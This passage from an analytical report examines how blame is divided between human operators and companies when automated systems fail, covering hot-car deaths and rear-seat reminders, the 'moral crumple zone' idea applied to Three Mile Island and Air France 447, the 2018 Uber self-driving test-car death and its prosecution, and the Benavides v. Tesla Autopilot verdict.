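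The fifth case, from Texas, suggests that differences between state laws aren't the whole explanation. A Texas grand jury declined to charge a father whose daughter died in 2011. Yet prosecutors in the state later won a conviction for criminally negligent homicide against a teacher who forgot her daughter and taught a full day of classes. An appeals court reversed the conviction in 2017 because the evidence didn't show serious blameworthiness. None of the five parents Breitfeld describes ended up with a conviction, so her examples make the legal risk look smaller than it is.

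Race and income may also affect who faces charges. Rollins has said there are "definitely disparities", but the Center for Health Journalism's *As summers get hotter, too many kids are dying in hot cars* notes that there is no conclusive data on who receives harsher sentences.

In Georgia, a parent can be charged with murder even when the police accept that the parent forgot the child. On July 29, 2026, a one-year-old boy died in Lawrenceville after about nine hours in a car outside the hospital where his mother worked. She told investigators that she had forgotten him after taking her two older children to day care (Croft and Nettles, 2026, *‘She forgot’*). She has been charged with second-degree murder but has not been convicted. In Georgia this offence carries a sentence of 10 to 30 years and doesn't require an intent to kill. It covers a death caused by second-degree cruelty to children,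 which can rest on criminal negligence.

Her lawyer calls the death a "good faith" mistake and says she had been working 12-hour shifts and staying up at night with a teething baby (Silva, 2026, *Attorney says mother in Lawrenceville hot car death made ‘good faith’ mistake*). On August 4 he asked prosecutors to drop the case and Congress to require technology that he says would have saved the boy (WSB-TV, 2026, *Attorney fights murder charge for mom in 1-year-old son’s hot car death*). A week later his attempt to negotiate away the murder charge failed in court (WSB-TV, 2026, *Gwinnett mom jailed on murder charge seeks bond before son’s funeral*). She was due back in court on September 9 to seek bond (Pratt and Lupiani, 2026, *Gwinnett mom charged in son's hot-car death seeking bond*).

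The lawyer may be right that a sensor would have saved the boy, but that could be true even if the mother was badly at fault. The claim helps her defence if it supports the further point that memory fails in a known way, which manufacturers and regulators can plan for better than an exhausted parent can.

### What an alert changes

Rollins told Butso that her organisation has documented 15 cases in which babies died in cars with door-logic reminders. Butso doesn't report whether the alerts sounded, whether the owners had switched them off, or whether the drivers had forgotten the children. The right judgment about blame could differ from one death to the next. The number also doesn't show how well reminders work, because it comes with no count of the children they saved.

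A parent who relied on an alert that failed may have a partial excuse. A parent who believes the child is at day care isn't waiting for a chime, so any reliance probably came earlier, for instance in giving up the habit of putting a work bag in the back seat because the car now gave a reminder. On Murray and Vargas's theory, depending on a reminder can be a way of being careful, so an unexpected failure should count in the parent's favour. If one of the 15 drivers had stopped for fuel, and the manual hadn't mentioned that switching off the engine would disarm the alert, that driver would have an excuse. It would be only partial, because the parent knew at the start of the trip that the child was in the car, and manuals tell drivers to check the back seat anyway. A driver who had turned the reminder off would not have this excuse, but a driver would have it if someone else who used the car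 had turned the reminder off without telling them.

If the alert did sound, a prosecutor could tell the jury that the driver was warned and walked away. That argument would be powerful in court, but hearing a door-logic chime doesn't make a driver aware that a child is in the back, and without that awareness the driver isn't reckless. A driver with a false memory of the drop-off hears a familiar sound about a seat they believe is empty. Diamond says that once habit has taken over, it may take a "highly salient and unique" cue to bring the plan back to mind, and a chime that sounds on most days isn't salient or unique. Any of the 15 drivers who dismissed an alert may have been careless, but probably in the way that most owners are. A driver who silenced an alarm for movement in a locked car, without looking inside, would be much more to blame.

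A manufacturer's responsibility depends on what it undertook to do. A company that fits door logic should describe it honestly and make it work as described, but it hasn't agreed to check the seat. Among the 15 deaths, the case against a manufacturer would be strongest if an alert had failed to sound after a routine stop, because some manufacturers already avoid that fault without an extra sensor. The case would be much weaker if the alert had sounded as the manual described. Even if a company owes damages for a poor design, the parent may still deserve some blame or face trial.

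Blaming a manufacturer for the limits of its reminder is somewhat awkward, since a company that fitted none would avoid this particular complaint. A law requiring detection in every new car, like the one the Georgia lawyer wants, would largely remove the problem by holding all manufacturers to the same standard.

### The false-security objection

Some people worry that reminders give parents a false sense of security, so that parents check less and more children die. The 15 deaths in cars with reminders aren't evidence of this, because some children would die in cars with an imperfect reminder even if it made every parent more careful. NHTSA's tests with dummies don't show whether parents check less either, because they measured what the cars did and not how parents behaved.

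A simple chime may not do much harm of this kind, because it can reduce only the checking that parents already do, and parents who think they could never forget a child probably do little. Other parents take precautions that they might drop. The Consumer Reports article suggests keeping a bag in the back seat and asking the day care to call if the child doesn't arrive. Replacing that call with a chime would be a mistake, because the call comes from someone who knows the child is missing, while the chime works only if the driver checks the back seat, and the driver may be sure that nothing is wrong.

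Yearly deaths nationwide have shown no clear trend as reminders have spread to many more models. Kids and Car Safety's *2026 Child Hot Car Deaths* (2026) lists 26 deaths up to November 7. The national figures show neither a large benefit nor a large harm from reminders, but many cars on the road are too old to have one, so even a substantial effect would be hard to see. A more direct test would record how often drivers look in the back seat before and after they get a car with a reminder. It should include cars with radar, because drivers have more reason to trust that the back seat is empty when a radar system gives no alert.

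## Air France 447, Three Mile Island and the moral crumple zone argument

When a rear-seat reminder fails, the parent is the person closest to the harm and the easiest to blame. Operators of complex machines are often in a similar position. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019, first version posted in April 2016), the anthropologist Elish argues that these operators can become moral crumple zones, blamed for failures they could have done little to prevent. Her two main cases are the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

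### Elish's argument

Elish's first premise is that automation spreads control among many people. What happens in an airliner or a power plant depends on the operator, the engineers who designed the software, the managers who decide on training and maintenance, and the regulators who approve the result. Her second premise is that responsibility doesn't spread the same way. US aviation rules still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and courts have upheld this, although on many flights the autopilot is in control for far longer than the pilot.

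Madeleine Clare Elish concludes that operators get more blame than their control over events would justify. The human then looks like the faulty part of a sound system, which protects the system's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

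Blame can fall on the pilot without anyone intending it. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, by that standard only the pilot can have failed.

Elish's claim is about public blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. She also describes an exception, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The cause was a software error that appeared when technicians typed certain commands quickly, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the story became public, investigators had spent months on it and already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also had no sign that anything was wrong except patients' reports of pain.

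### What the operators at Three Mile Island could see

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania accidentally stopped the flow of water that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling loop. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure but stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

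An emergency system automatically began pumping water into the reactor at 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators cut the flow to less than 100, and over a third of the uranium core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the emergency system alone, even with a valve stuck open.

They turned the water down because their instruments seemed to show too much of it.

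| What the operators could see | What was happening |
|---|---|
| A light showing that the relief valve had been sent a signal to close | The valve was still open |
| A high water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling loop | The reactor was losing water |
| Emergency feedwater pumps running | Closed valves blocked the water for the first eight minutes |
| Separate readings of pressure and temperature | Together they meant that the cooling water was turning to steam |
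| More than 100 alarms | A few of them mattered, but nothing on the panel picked these out |

Some important indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that logged the alarms ran more than an hour behind.

Elish makes the operators look slightly more helpless than they were. She writes that no indicator in the control room showed the closed feedwater valves. But the President's Commission's report, as quoted by the American Institute of Physics, describes two lights that did. A maintenance tag covered one of them, and no one knows why the operator missed the other. The operators also ignored other signs that the relief valve was open. However, the Commission reported a shift supervisor's testimony that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in that room, which made one more light easy to miss.

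Other people had much longer to prevent the accident. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor came from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also wrongly interfered with the emergency water, but the reactor was at only 9 percent power and the incident did no serious harm. The President's Commission found that a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote a memorandum thirteen months before Three Mile Island urging the company to give operators clear instructions, but no new instructions followed. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an engineer at another utility had noticed the same danger, but nobody warned the plants.

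Elish's evidence that the operators took the blame comes largely from the press. Two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story began by saying that the operators had made things much worse "because they could not tell what was happening in the reactor", and mentioned the poor design of the control room only at the end. The headline supports Elish better than the story does, because the story's first sentence gives a reason to excuse the operators.

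### From lost airspeed to a stall

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on May 31, 2009, with 228 people on board. The A330's computers translate the pilot's stick inputs into movements of the control surfaces, and they normally override any input that would cause a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The computers need reliable airspeed readings from pitot probes, which are small tubes on the outside of the aircraft.

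*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructs the flight. The captain went to rest at about 2:02 a.m. UTC, leaving two copilots at the controls. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes, and the stall protection was lost too. The copilot in the right seat took over and pulled the nose up. Eleven seconds later his colleague said, "we've lost the speeds", and then asked him several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing and losing speed.

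At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot selected takeoff thrust and pulled up again. About 15 seconds later all three airspeed displays agreed, so the original fault had lasted only about a minute. By then the aircraft was close to its peak of 38,000 feet and entering a deep stall. The warning sounded for 54 seconds without either pilot mentioning it. When the captain returned at about 2:11:42, the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea at 2:14:28.

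The stall warning's design made recovery harder. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings of the wing's angle and the warning stopped. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Elish is right that this punished the correct action. But this flaw can't explain what happened in the first 54 seconds, when the warning was continuous and accurate.

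BEA listed six events in the accident: the loss of consistent airspeed readings, followed by five things the crew did or failed to do. Most of the factors BEA used to explain those five were outside the crew's control. Both copilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator, but never at high altitude, and neither had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude. The cockpit displayed no clear message that the airspeed readings disagreed. Airbus and Air France already knew about icing in the airspeed probes and had decided to replace them, and the first aircraft got new ones two days before the crash. The European regulator had studied earlier cases and decided not to make the replacement compulsory.

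### How the press and the courts assigned blame

Elish says American news outlets reduced this to a story about pilots. She cites a CNN article headlined "Final Air France crash report says pilots failed to react swiftly", which didn't mention the known problem with the probes until its second half. The US magazine Flying also traced almost all of the events to "crew training and expectations", although airlines and pilots are both responsible for training. Coverage elsewhere was more balanced. The German broadcaster DW's *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012) opened with faulty sensors and inadequate training. A few articles can't show how most of the public judged the pilots.

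BEA doesn't apportion blame, but French courts have since done so. In April 2023 a lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. It found some "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On May 21, 2026, the Paris appeals court convicted both companies. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", as reported in AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), and fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros. Both said they would appeal, according to Newsday (2026).

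The conviction goes further than Elish, who never claimed that the pilots bore no responsibility. It shows that a moral crumple zone need not be permanent. But it came 17 years after the crash, and a fine of 225,000 euros is trivial for companies of that size.

### Was the blame misplaced or only incomplete?

Elish's cases are clearer examples of incomplete blame than of misattributed responsibility, which is how she describes them. She accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. The President's Commission called their actions the major factor in turning an incident into a serious accident. But it traced those actions to poor training, confusing procedures, a failure to apply earlier lessons and a badly designed control room, and it held the utility, its suppliers and the regulator responsible for these problems. It concluded that, with so many deficiencies, an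 accident of this kind was bound to happen eventually.

A manager can bear serious moral blame without the operator bearing any less, whereas a jury dividing damages has to take a percentage from one party to give it to another. Evidence against a company reduces the operator's blame only if it shows that the operator knew less, or could do less, than people assumed. At Three Mile Island, the misleading valve light and the training that left operators unprepared for a slow leak both show this. The managers' failure to fix filters that kept clogging was also a serious fault, but it has no bearing on whether the operators should have turned down the emergency water.

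The Air France pilots are harder to judge. Their aircraft responded normally to the controls until it stalled, and Elish grants that they had enough information to react. They lacked preparation, however. BEA found that other crews had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure for lost airspeed, so these two pilots' failure to use it is weak evidence that they were worse than other pilots. But those other crews landed safely, and pulling the nose up through a long stall warning was a much rarer mistake. Startle and poor training probably excuse much of that mistake, but perhaps not all of it.

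### How much control a person must lack

Elish writes of operators with "limited control" but sets no threshold. Read literally, the phrase would cover everyone who runs a complex machine. Her examples vary widely. The Therac-25 technicians couldn't tell that anything was wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island knew something was wrong but not what it was. The Air France pilots had working controls and, after about a minute, working airspeed displays.

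It makes more sense to say that an operator is in a moral crumple zone when their share of the blame is clearly larger than their share of the realistic chances to prevent the harm. Those chances depend heavily on time. The Air France copilots had 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the continuous stall warning, while Babcock & Wilcox had 13 months to send out a set of instructions. Hindsight exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because companies also receive warnings about accidents that never happen. Even so, a company has far more time than a pilot to investigate a warning.

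This comparison also limits how far a careless operator can use the idea as an excuse. Elish discusses the safety operator in the 2018 Uber crash as a likely moral crumple zone, but that operator may have been careless. One test is whether an attentive person with ordinary training would have prevented the harm in the same position. If so, and the operator chose not to pay attention, the operator is still at fault, and so is the company for its bad design. If ordinary people regularly fail in that position, most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the job.

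Companies can misuse the idea too. If an accident came from interactions among many people and parts, each company can argue that its contribution was small or uncertain. The 2023 acquittal rested on such a doubt, as the court found imprudence but no certain link to the crash. Blaming "the system" is fair to the operator, but someone still has to identify the people in it who could have acted and didn't.

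### Responsibility gaps and liability sinks

The philosopher Andreas Matthias had raised nearly the opposite worry in his 2004 article *The responsibility gap*. When a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, neither its makers nor its users can fully predict what it will do. If responsibility requires control, and nobody has enough control over such a machine, then nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm it does. Matthias thought society would have to stop using these machines or accept that the usual ways of assigning responsibility fail for them.

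Matthias worried that no one would be answerable, while Elish worried that the wrong person would be blamed. Both can happen at once, because people who find no one to hold responsible may blame the nearest human. Neither of the accidents Elish discusses involved a real responsibility gap, because the machines didn't learn, and engineers, managers and regulators had known about the danger beforehand. In cases like these, claiming that there was a gap would help the companies avoid blame. Even when a machine does learn, a company can be to blame for releasing something it knows it can't predict.

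In 2024 Tom Lawton and colleagues raised a related worry about medicine, warning that clinicians could become "liability sinks" for AI. When a system recommends a treatment, the clinician checks that it looks sensible and remains legally accountable for the decision, but may have no way of knowing how the system reached its recommendation. Elish left legal liability aside, so this extends her argument. A clinician could also be liable without anyone thinking them blameworthy, which would be unfair in a different way, because the developer or the hospital would have created the risk.

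### People "in the loop" of AI systems

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply Elish's idea to AI more generally. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model performs.) They draw lessons from disasters including Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. One lesson, "Kick the Can", is that organisations push difficult decisions down to operators or users, then attribute bad outcomes to misuse or failure to follow procedures. Putting a "human in the loop" to review an AI system's output can serve this purpose, because an organisation that relies on the reviewer's judgment can avoid asking whether the system was suitable for the work.

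Kroll and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that recommends a medicine the patient shouldn't take. The nurse who has to review its advice gets the blame for not catching the mistake. They argue that professionals in this position must fill the gap between a rigid tool and their own judgment, often without the information to do it well.

The nurse example is hypothetical, and whether the blame would be unfair depends on details it leaves out. Checking for unsuitable medicines is an ordinary part of nursing. If the nurse has the patient's records and enough time to read them, the review gives the nurse real control, and missing an obvious error could be negligent. If the hospital has cut staff because the chatbot saves time, and the chatbot's advice is nearly always right, then the nurse has the kind of monitoring task that Bainbridge thought people could not do well. The hospital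 would then bear much of the blame for relying on the nurse to catch errors.

Kroll and colleagues also quote a safety principle from 1915, when factory owners and machine designers routinely blamed injuries on workers. Under this principle, if safety depends on an action by the operator, the machine should make it mechanically impossible to continue without that action. The school-bus alarm that a driver can switch off only from behind the last row follows this principle. It is harder to apply to the nurse, because software can require a click on "reviewed" but can't make anyone think about the prescription.

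## The 2018 Uber test-car death and the prosecution of the safety operator

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat. Uber paid her to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake, but she was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. That makes her a harder case for Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone than the Air France pilots, who were at least trying to fly the aircraft.

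Uber intended the system to eventually drive mapped routes without human help, which would make it Level 4. During the tests, though, the operator had to keep watch throughout, like the driver of a Level 2 car.

### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, published the fullest account of the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its staff built a timeline from the car's data and cameras.

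| Seconds before impact | The car's system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and labels her a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Label switches between "vehicle" and "other"; no collision predicted | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Label changes to "bicycle"; no collision predicted | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Label changes to "other", partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around her | Looking down |
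| 1.2 | Label changes back to "bicycle", now in the car's path; one-second hold on braking begins | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Hold ends; an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | System disengages at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the label changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it never detected that she was walking across the road. Uber's engineers also hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

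At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian within its braking limits, but hard braking would still have reduced the impact speed. Uber had programmed the car not to brake hard in that situation. Its engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary braking, so in an emergency the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it braked hard only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

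The car was a Volvo XC90 with factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber had set both to switch off whenever its own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. The factory system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver hadn't responded, the car would have missed her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo specified pedestrian braking only up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed for most of the approach. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-created the crash on a track with a dummy, a standard XC90 either stopped in time or hit the dummy at a much lower speed.

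Uber had switched the Volvo system off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Yet within nine months of the crash, Uber had changed its radar frequency, agreed with Volvo on how to prioritize the commands, and was running both systems together.

### What Vasquez was doing, and what she could have done

A camera inside the car recorded Vasquez's gaze. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. On her first lap of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the road where the crash later happened. According to a streaming service's records, her account was playing a television show from 9:16 p.m. until 9:59, a minute after the crash.

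Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet on which operators logged events, but the tablet's data showed no activity at that time. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that in 2023 her lawyers said she was looking at a staff messaging program on a work phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The bottom of the console was outside the camera's view, so the video doesn't show what she was looking at. Reading work messages would be a better excuse than watching television, but she would still have been neglecting the road, and Uber banned operators from using phones.

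The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. The car came out of a curve 243 feet and 3.9 seconds before impact. Streetlights lit the road and nothing blocked the view. Full braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve would have stopped the car in time. That estimate looks cautious, since a car at that speed needs only about 70 feet to stop at the braking rate police measured. 12News' *Backup driver of self-driving Uber car takes plea deal for fatal crash* reports that Vasquez had less than a second to react, which is roughly the time she had left after looking up.

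A person supervising a car that usually brakes by itself, however, can't react as quickly as an attentive driver, because they must first judge whether the car is about to brake. Uber's software gave no sign that it was holding off braking. Marc Green says on the website Visual Expert that the police ignored how much worse people perform when supervising a self-driving car than when driving. A supervisor would have spent some of the two to four seconds working out what the car was doing. An attentive one would still probably have had time at least to slow the car, which could have given Herzberg time to get clear.

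### The job Uber designed

When Vasquez began training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other logged events on a laptop from the passenger seat. That autumn Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both tasks to one person, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. A colleague in the passenger seat might have seen Herzberg, and would probably have discouraged Vasquez from looking at a phone for a third of the trip.

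The work was repetitive. Vasquez had completed the same 11.2-mile loop 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times. Uber required a break after four and a half hours of driving and recommended one every two and a half hours, although people monitoring a system usually lose attention much sooner. After the crash, Uber limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift and required a break after two.

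Every car had a camera facing the driver, so managers could have checked whether operators were watching the road. They seldom reviewed the videos, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and they dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed a video of Vasquez, who received a reward for good performance in the last quarter of 2017.

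Uber also knew that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks. It trained operators to watch for them, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators said they routinely saw real pedestrians do this. Uber therefore relied on the operator to handle a common hazard that its software handled badly. The training makes it harder for Vasquez to plead ignorance of the danger, and for Uber to defend removing the second operator and disabling the factory automatic emergency braking.

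### How NTSB ranked the causes

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also listed three contributing factors at Uber: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency (the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it seldom fails). It attributed all three to Uber's poor safety culture. At the time of the crash, Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

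In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects that NTSB stressed that operators inevitably lose vigilance and then, inexplicably, named the operator as the probable cause. NTSB's position isn't strictly contradictory, because a lapse can be both predictable and the most direct cause of a crash. But NTSB doesn't explain why it ranks the operator's lapse above the company's decisions. The reason can't be that only Vasquez could have prevented the death, since the car's factory braking system would probably have prevented it too.

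The ranking also doesn't apportion blame, because the NTSB doesn't assign fault. Federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. The Board criticised Uber in seven of its 19 findings, while only two concern Vasquez's conduct. In a concurring statement, its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable". He blamed automation complacency both for Vasquez's inattention and for Uber's decision to do without a second person. A single probable cause is easier to report than a list of findings, however, and LAist, reporting on the plea hearing, called Vasquez's failure "the main cause".

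### The criminal case

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash. Tempe police called the crash "entirely avoidable", according to Insurance Journal (2019), and said Vasquez could face a vehicular manslaughter charge. The Maricopa County Attorney's Office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest.

In a letter of March 4, 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Polk (2019) cited a thorough review of the evidence but gave no other reasons. She sent the case back to Maricopa County and recommended that an expert analyze the crash video to establish what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". She thought the video probably misrepresented what had happened. The NTSB published its findings about Uber's safety culture eight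 months later.

Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on September 15, 2020. *Uber safety driver charged* (Butcher, 2020) reported that she pleaded not guilty. On July 28, 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The Superior Court of Arizona's *Sentencing Order* (2023) records a sentence of three years' supervised probation, with restitution for any economic loss to the victims. The court left open whether the offence was a felony, and could treat it as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, which was due to end in July 2026.

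In Arizona, endangerment requires recklessness, while negligent homicide requires only criminal negligence. Vasquez therefore admitted to a more blameworthy state of mind than the original charge required, though for an offence that doesn't require a death. Her guilty plea was part of a deal, so it is weak evidence of what she knew.

At the hearing the prosecutor said that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer, Albert Morrison, asked for six months of unsupervised probation. He argued that a crash was "not a question of if but when" because Uber had put her in the car without a second employee. Both arguments could be right, since an employer can give someone a single job and set it up so that people will often fail at it.

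### Does the crumple-zone idea fit?

The best evidence against treating Vasquez as a moral crumple zone is the timing of her inattention. She put a phone in the console about 15 minutes before setting off, and the show started about three minutes before the car reached a public road. Mackworth's observers got worse at watching even though they were trying, whereas Vasquez appears to have arranged a distraction in advance. Kroll and colleagues advise people who analyse accidents to generally assume that operators acted in good faith and used their best judgment. That assumption is hard to maintain here unless the defence's account of the phones is true.

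Dozens of uneventful trips probably made looking away feel safe to Vasquez. This helps to explain her choice but excuses it only slightly, just as a driver who has often texted without crashing is still to blame when a crash happens. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, asks whether anyone could reasonably have responded instantly, but her control did not depend only on the last few seconds. She could have put the phone away at any point in the 39 minutes before the crash.

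The evidence against Uber is also strong, and mostly separate from the evidence against Vasquez. The 18 violations gave managers clear warning that operators used phones, and they had about five months after removing the second operator to start checking the videos regularly. They could also have left the Volvo's automatic emergency braking on, which would have protected Herzberg even if Vasquez had fallen asleep. None of this makes Vasquez's conduct any better, but Uber probably deserves at least as much blame as she does.

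Elish's idea fits the criminal case better than it fits the question of whether Vasquez was at fault. Only Vasquez faced a criminal charge, although people at Uber had more chances to prevent the death and more time to use them. Uber paid a settlement, ended its Arizona tests and faced severe public criticism from the NTSB, but no manager had to answer in court for the decision to rely on a single, rarely checked operator.

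How much of the blame should move from Vasquez to Uber depends partly on how many other operators behaved as she did. If most of the 254 operators in Tempe regularly looked away for long periods, the job probably demanded more attention than Uber could expect of ordinary people. If nearly all of them kept watching, her choice was unusual and she deserves more of the blame. The 18 violations don't show how common the behavior was, because Uber recorded only the checks that found a violation, so nobody knows how many operators its managers checked.

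## Benavides v. Tesla: how a jury divided fault between driver and manufacturer

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami divided fault between a driver and a manufacturer for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system. It assigned 67 percent to the driver, George McGee, and 33 percent to Tesla. This was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). No court weighed Vasquez's fault against Uber's in this way, because she pleaded guilty and the company settled.

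### The crash on Card Sound Road

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts, most of which the two sides agreed on. McGee bought his Model S in early 2019, hoping its driving features would help on his 100-mile trips from Boca Raton to Key Largo. On April 25 he was a few miles from home, on a mostly unlit two-lane road, with Autopilot on. The car had limited its speed to 45 mph because it wasn't on a highway, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took it up to 62 mph. The cruise control would not brake while his foot was on the pedal, but the car kept steering.

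The driver dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T intersection and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the far side. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing next to the Tahoe. The impact pushed it into them, killing her and seriously injuring him.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible alert and never braked. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the impact. The two sides disagreed about whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had also disabled the automatic emergency braking.

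McGee had far more control than the motorway driver who has two seconds to notice that the car isn't stopping. He admitted that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet, which is about 11 seconds at 62 mph. He also knew the stop sign was there, because he drove the road every week.

What the driver knew about the car's abilities is less clear. He testified that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that stopping at signs was his job, and that the car would not do it for him. But he also said he expected the car to avoid crashes and to stop for a parked car. Those beliefs are compatible, since a car could brake for an obstacle without being able to read a sign. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had similarly claimed in 2016 that the radar would make the car brake for any large, dense object, even one the vision system didn't recognise.

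There is no evidence that McGee heard Musk say this, though he thought he had watched videos about the car, including one of people driving a Tesla without their hands. His account of what he expected also came after the crash, when he had an obvious reason to want Tesla to share the blame. On the night of the crash, he told police he had been using "cruise control". Even if he believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle, that doesn't excuse running a stop sign he knew it would ignore.

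### The claims and Tesla's defence

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla under strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Stempel (2025) reports that Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation before trial. The jury heard the other two claims, defective design and failure to warn.

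According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, the plaintiffs faulted the design because it didn't restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, had no camera to check that the driver was watching, and didn't brake for hazards outside the car's lane. Bloom allowed the failure-to-warn claim partly because drivers might struggle to find Autopilot's risks explained in a manual they had to read on the car's touchscreen.

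Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding in the dark, with his foot on the accelerator and his eyes off the road, and he admitted that he would have stopped if he had been paying attention. Tesla said it had tested the top-rated driver-assistance cars of 2019 and found that none could have avoided the collision. It also said the plaintiffs' experts could not name a car from that year with all the features they wanted.

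The point that no car has all three features is weaker than it sounds, because a design can be defective for lacking just one. Restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would probably have been the easiest to add. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads. The car had already detected that it was on another kind of road and lowered its speed limit, so Tesla could presumably have made it disable Autosteer there too. The NTSB had recommended limits of this kind to Tesla and five other manufacturers after a fatal crash in 2016.

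The case for braking for objects outside the lane is much less convincing. A car that brakes for every object near the road will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and another car may then hit it from behind. One of the plaintiffs' experts, Alan Moore, never firmly concluded that the emergency braking should have activated.

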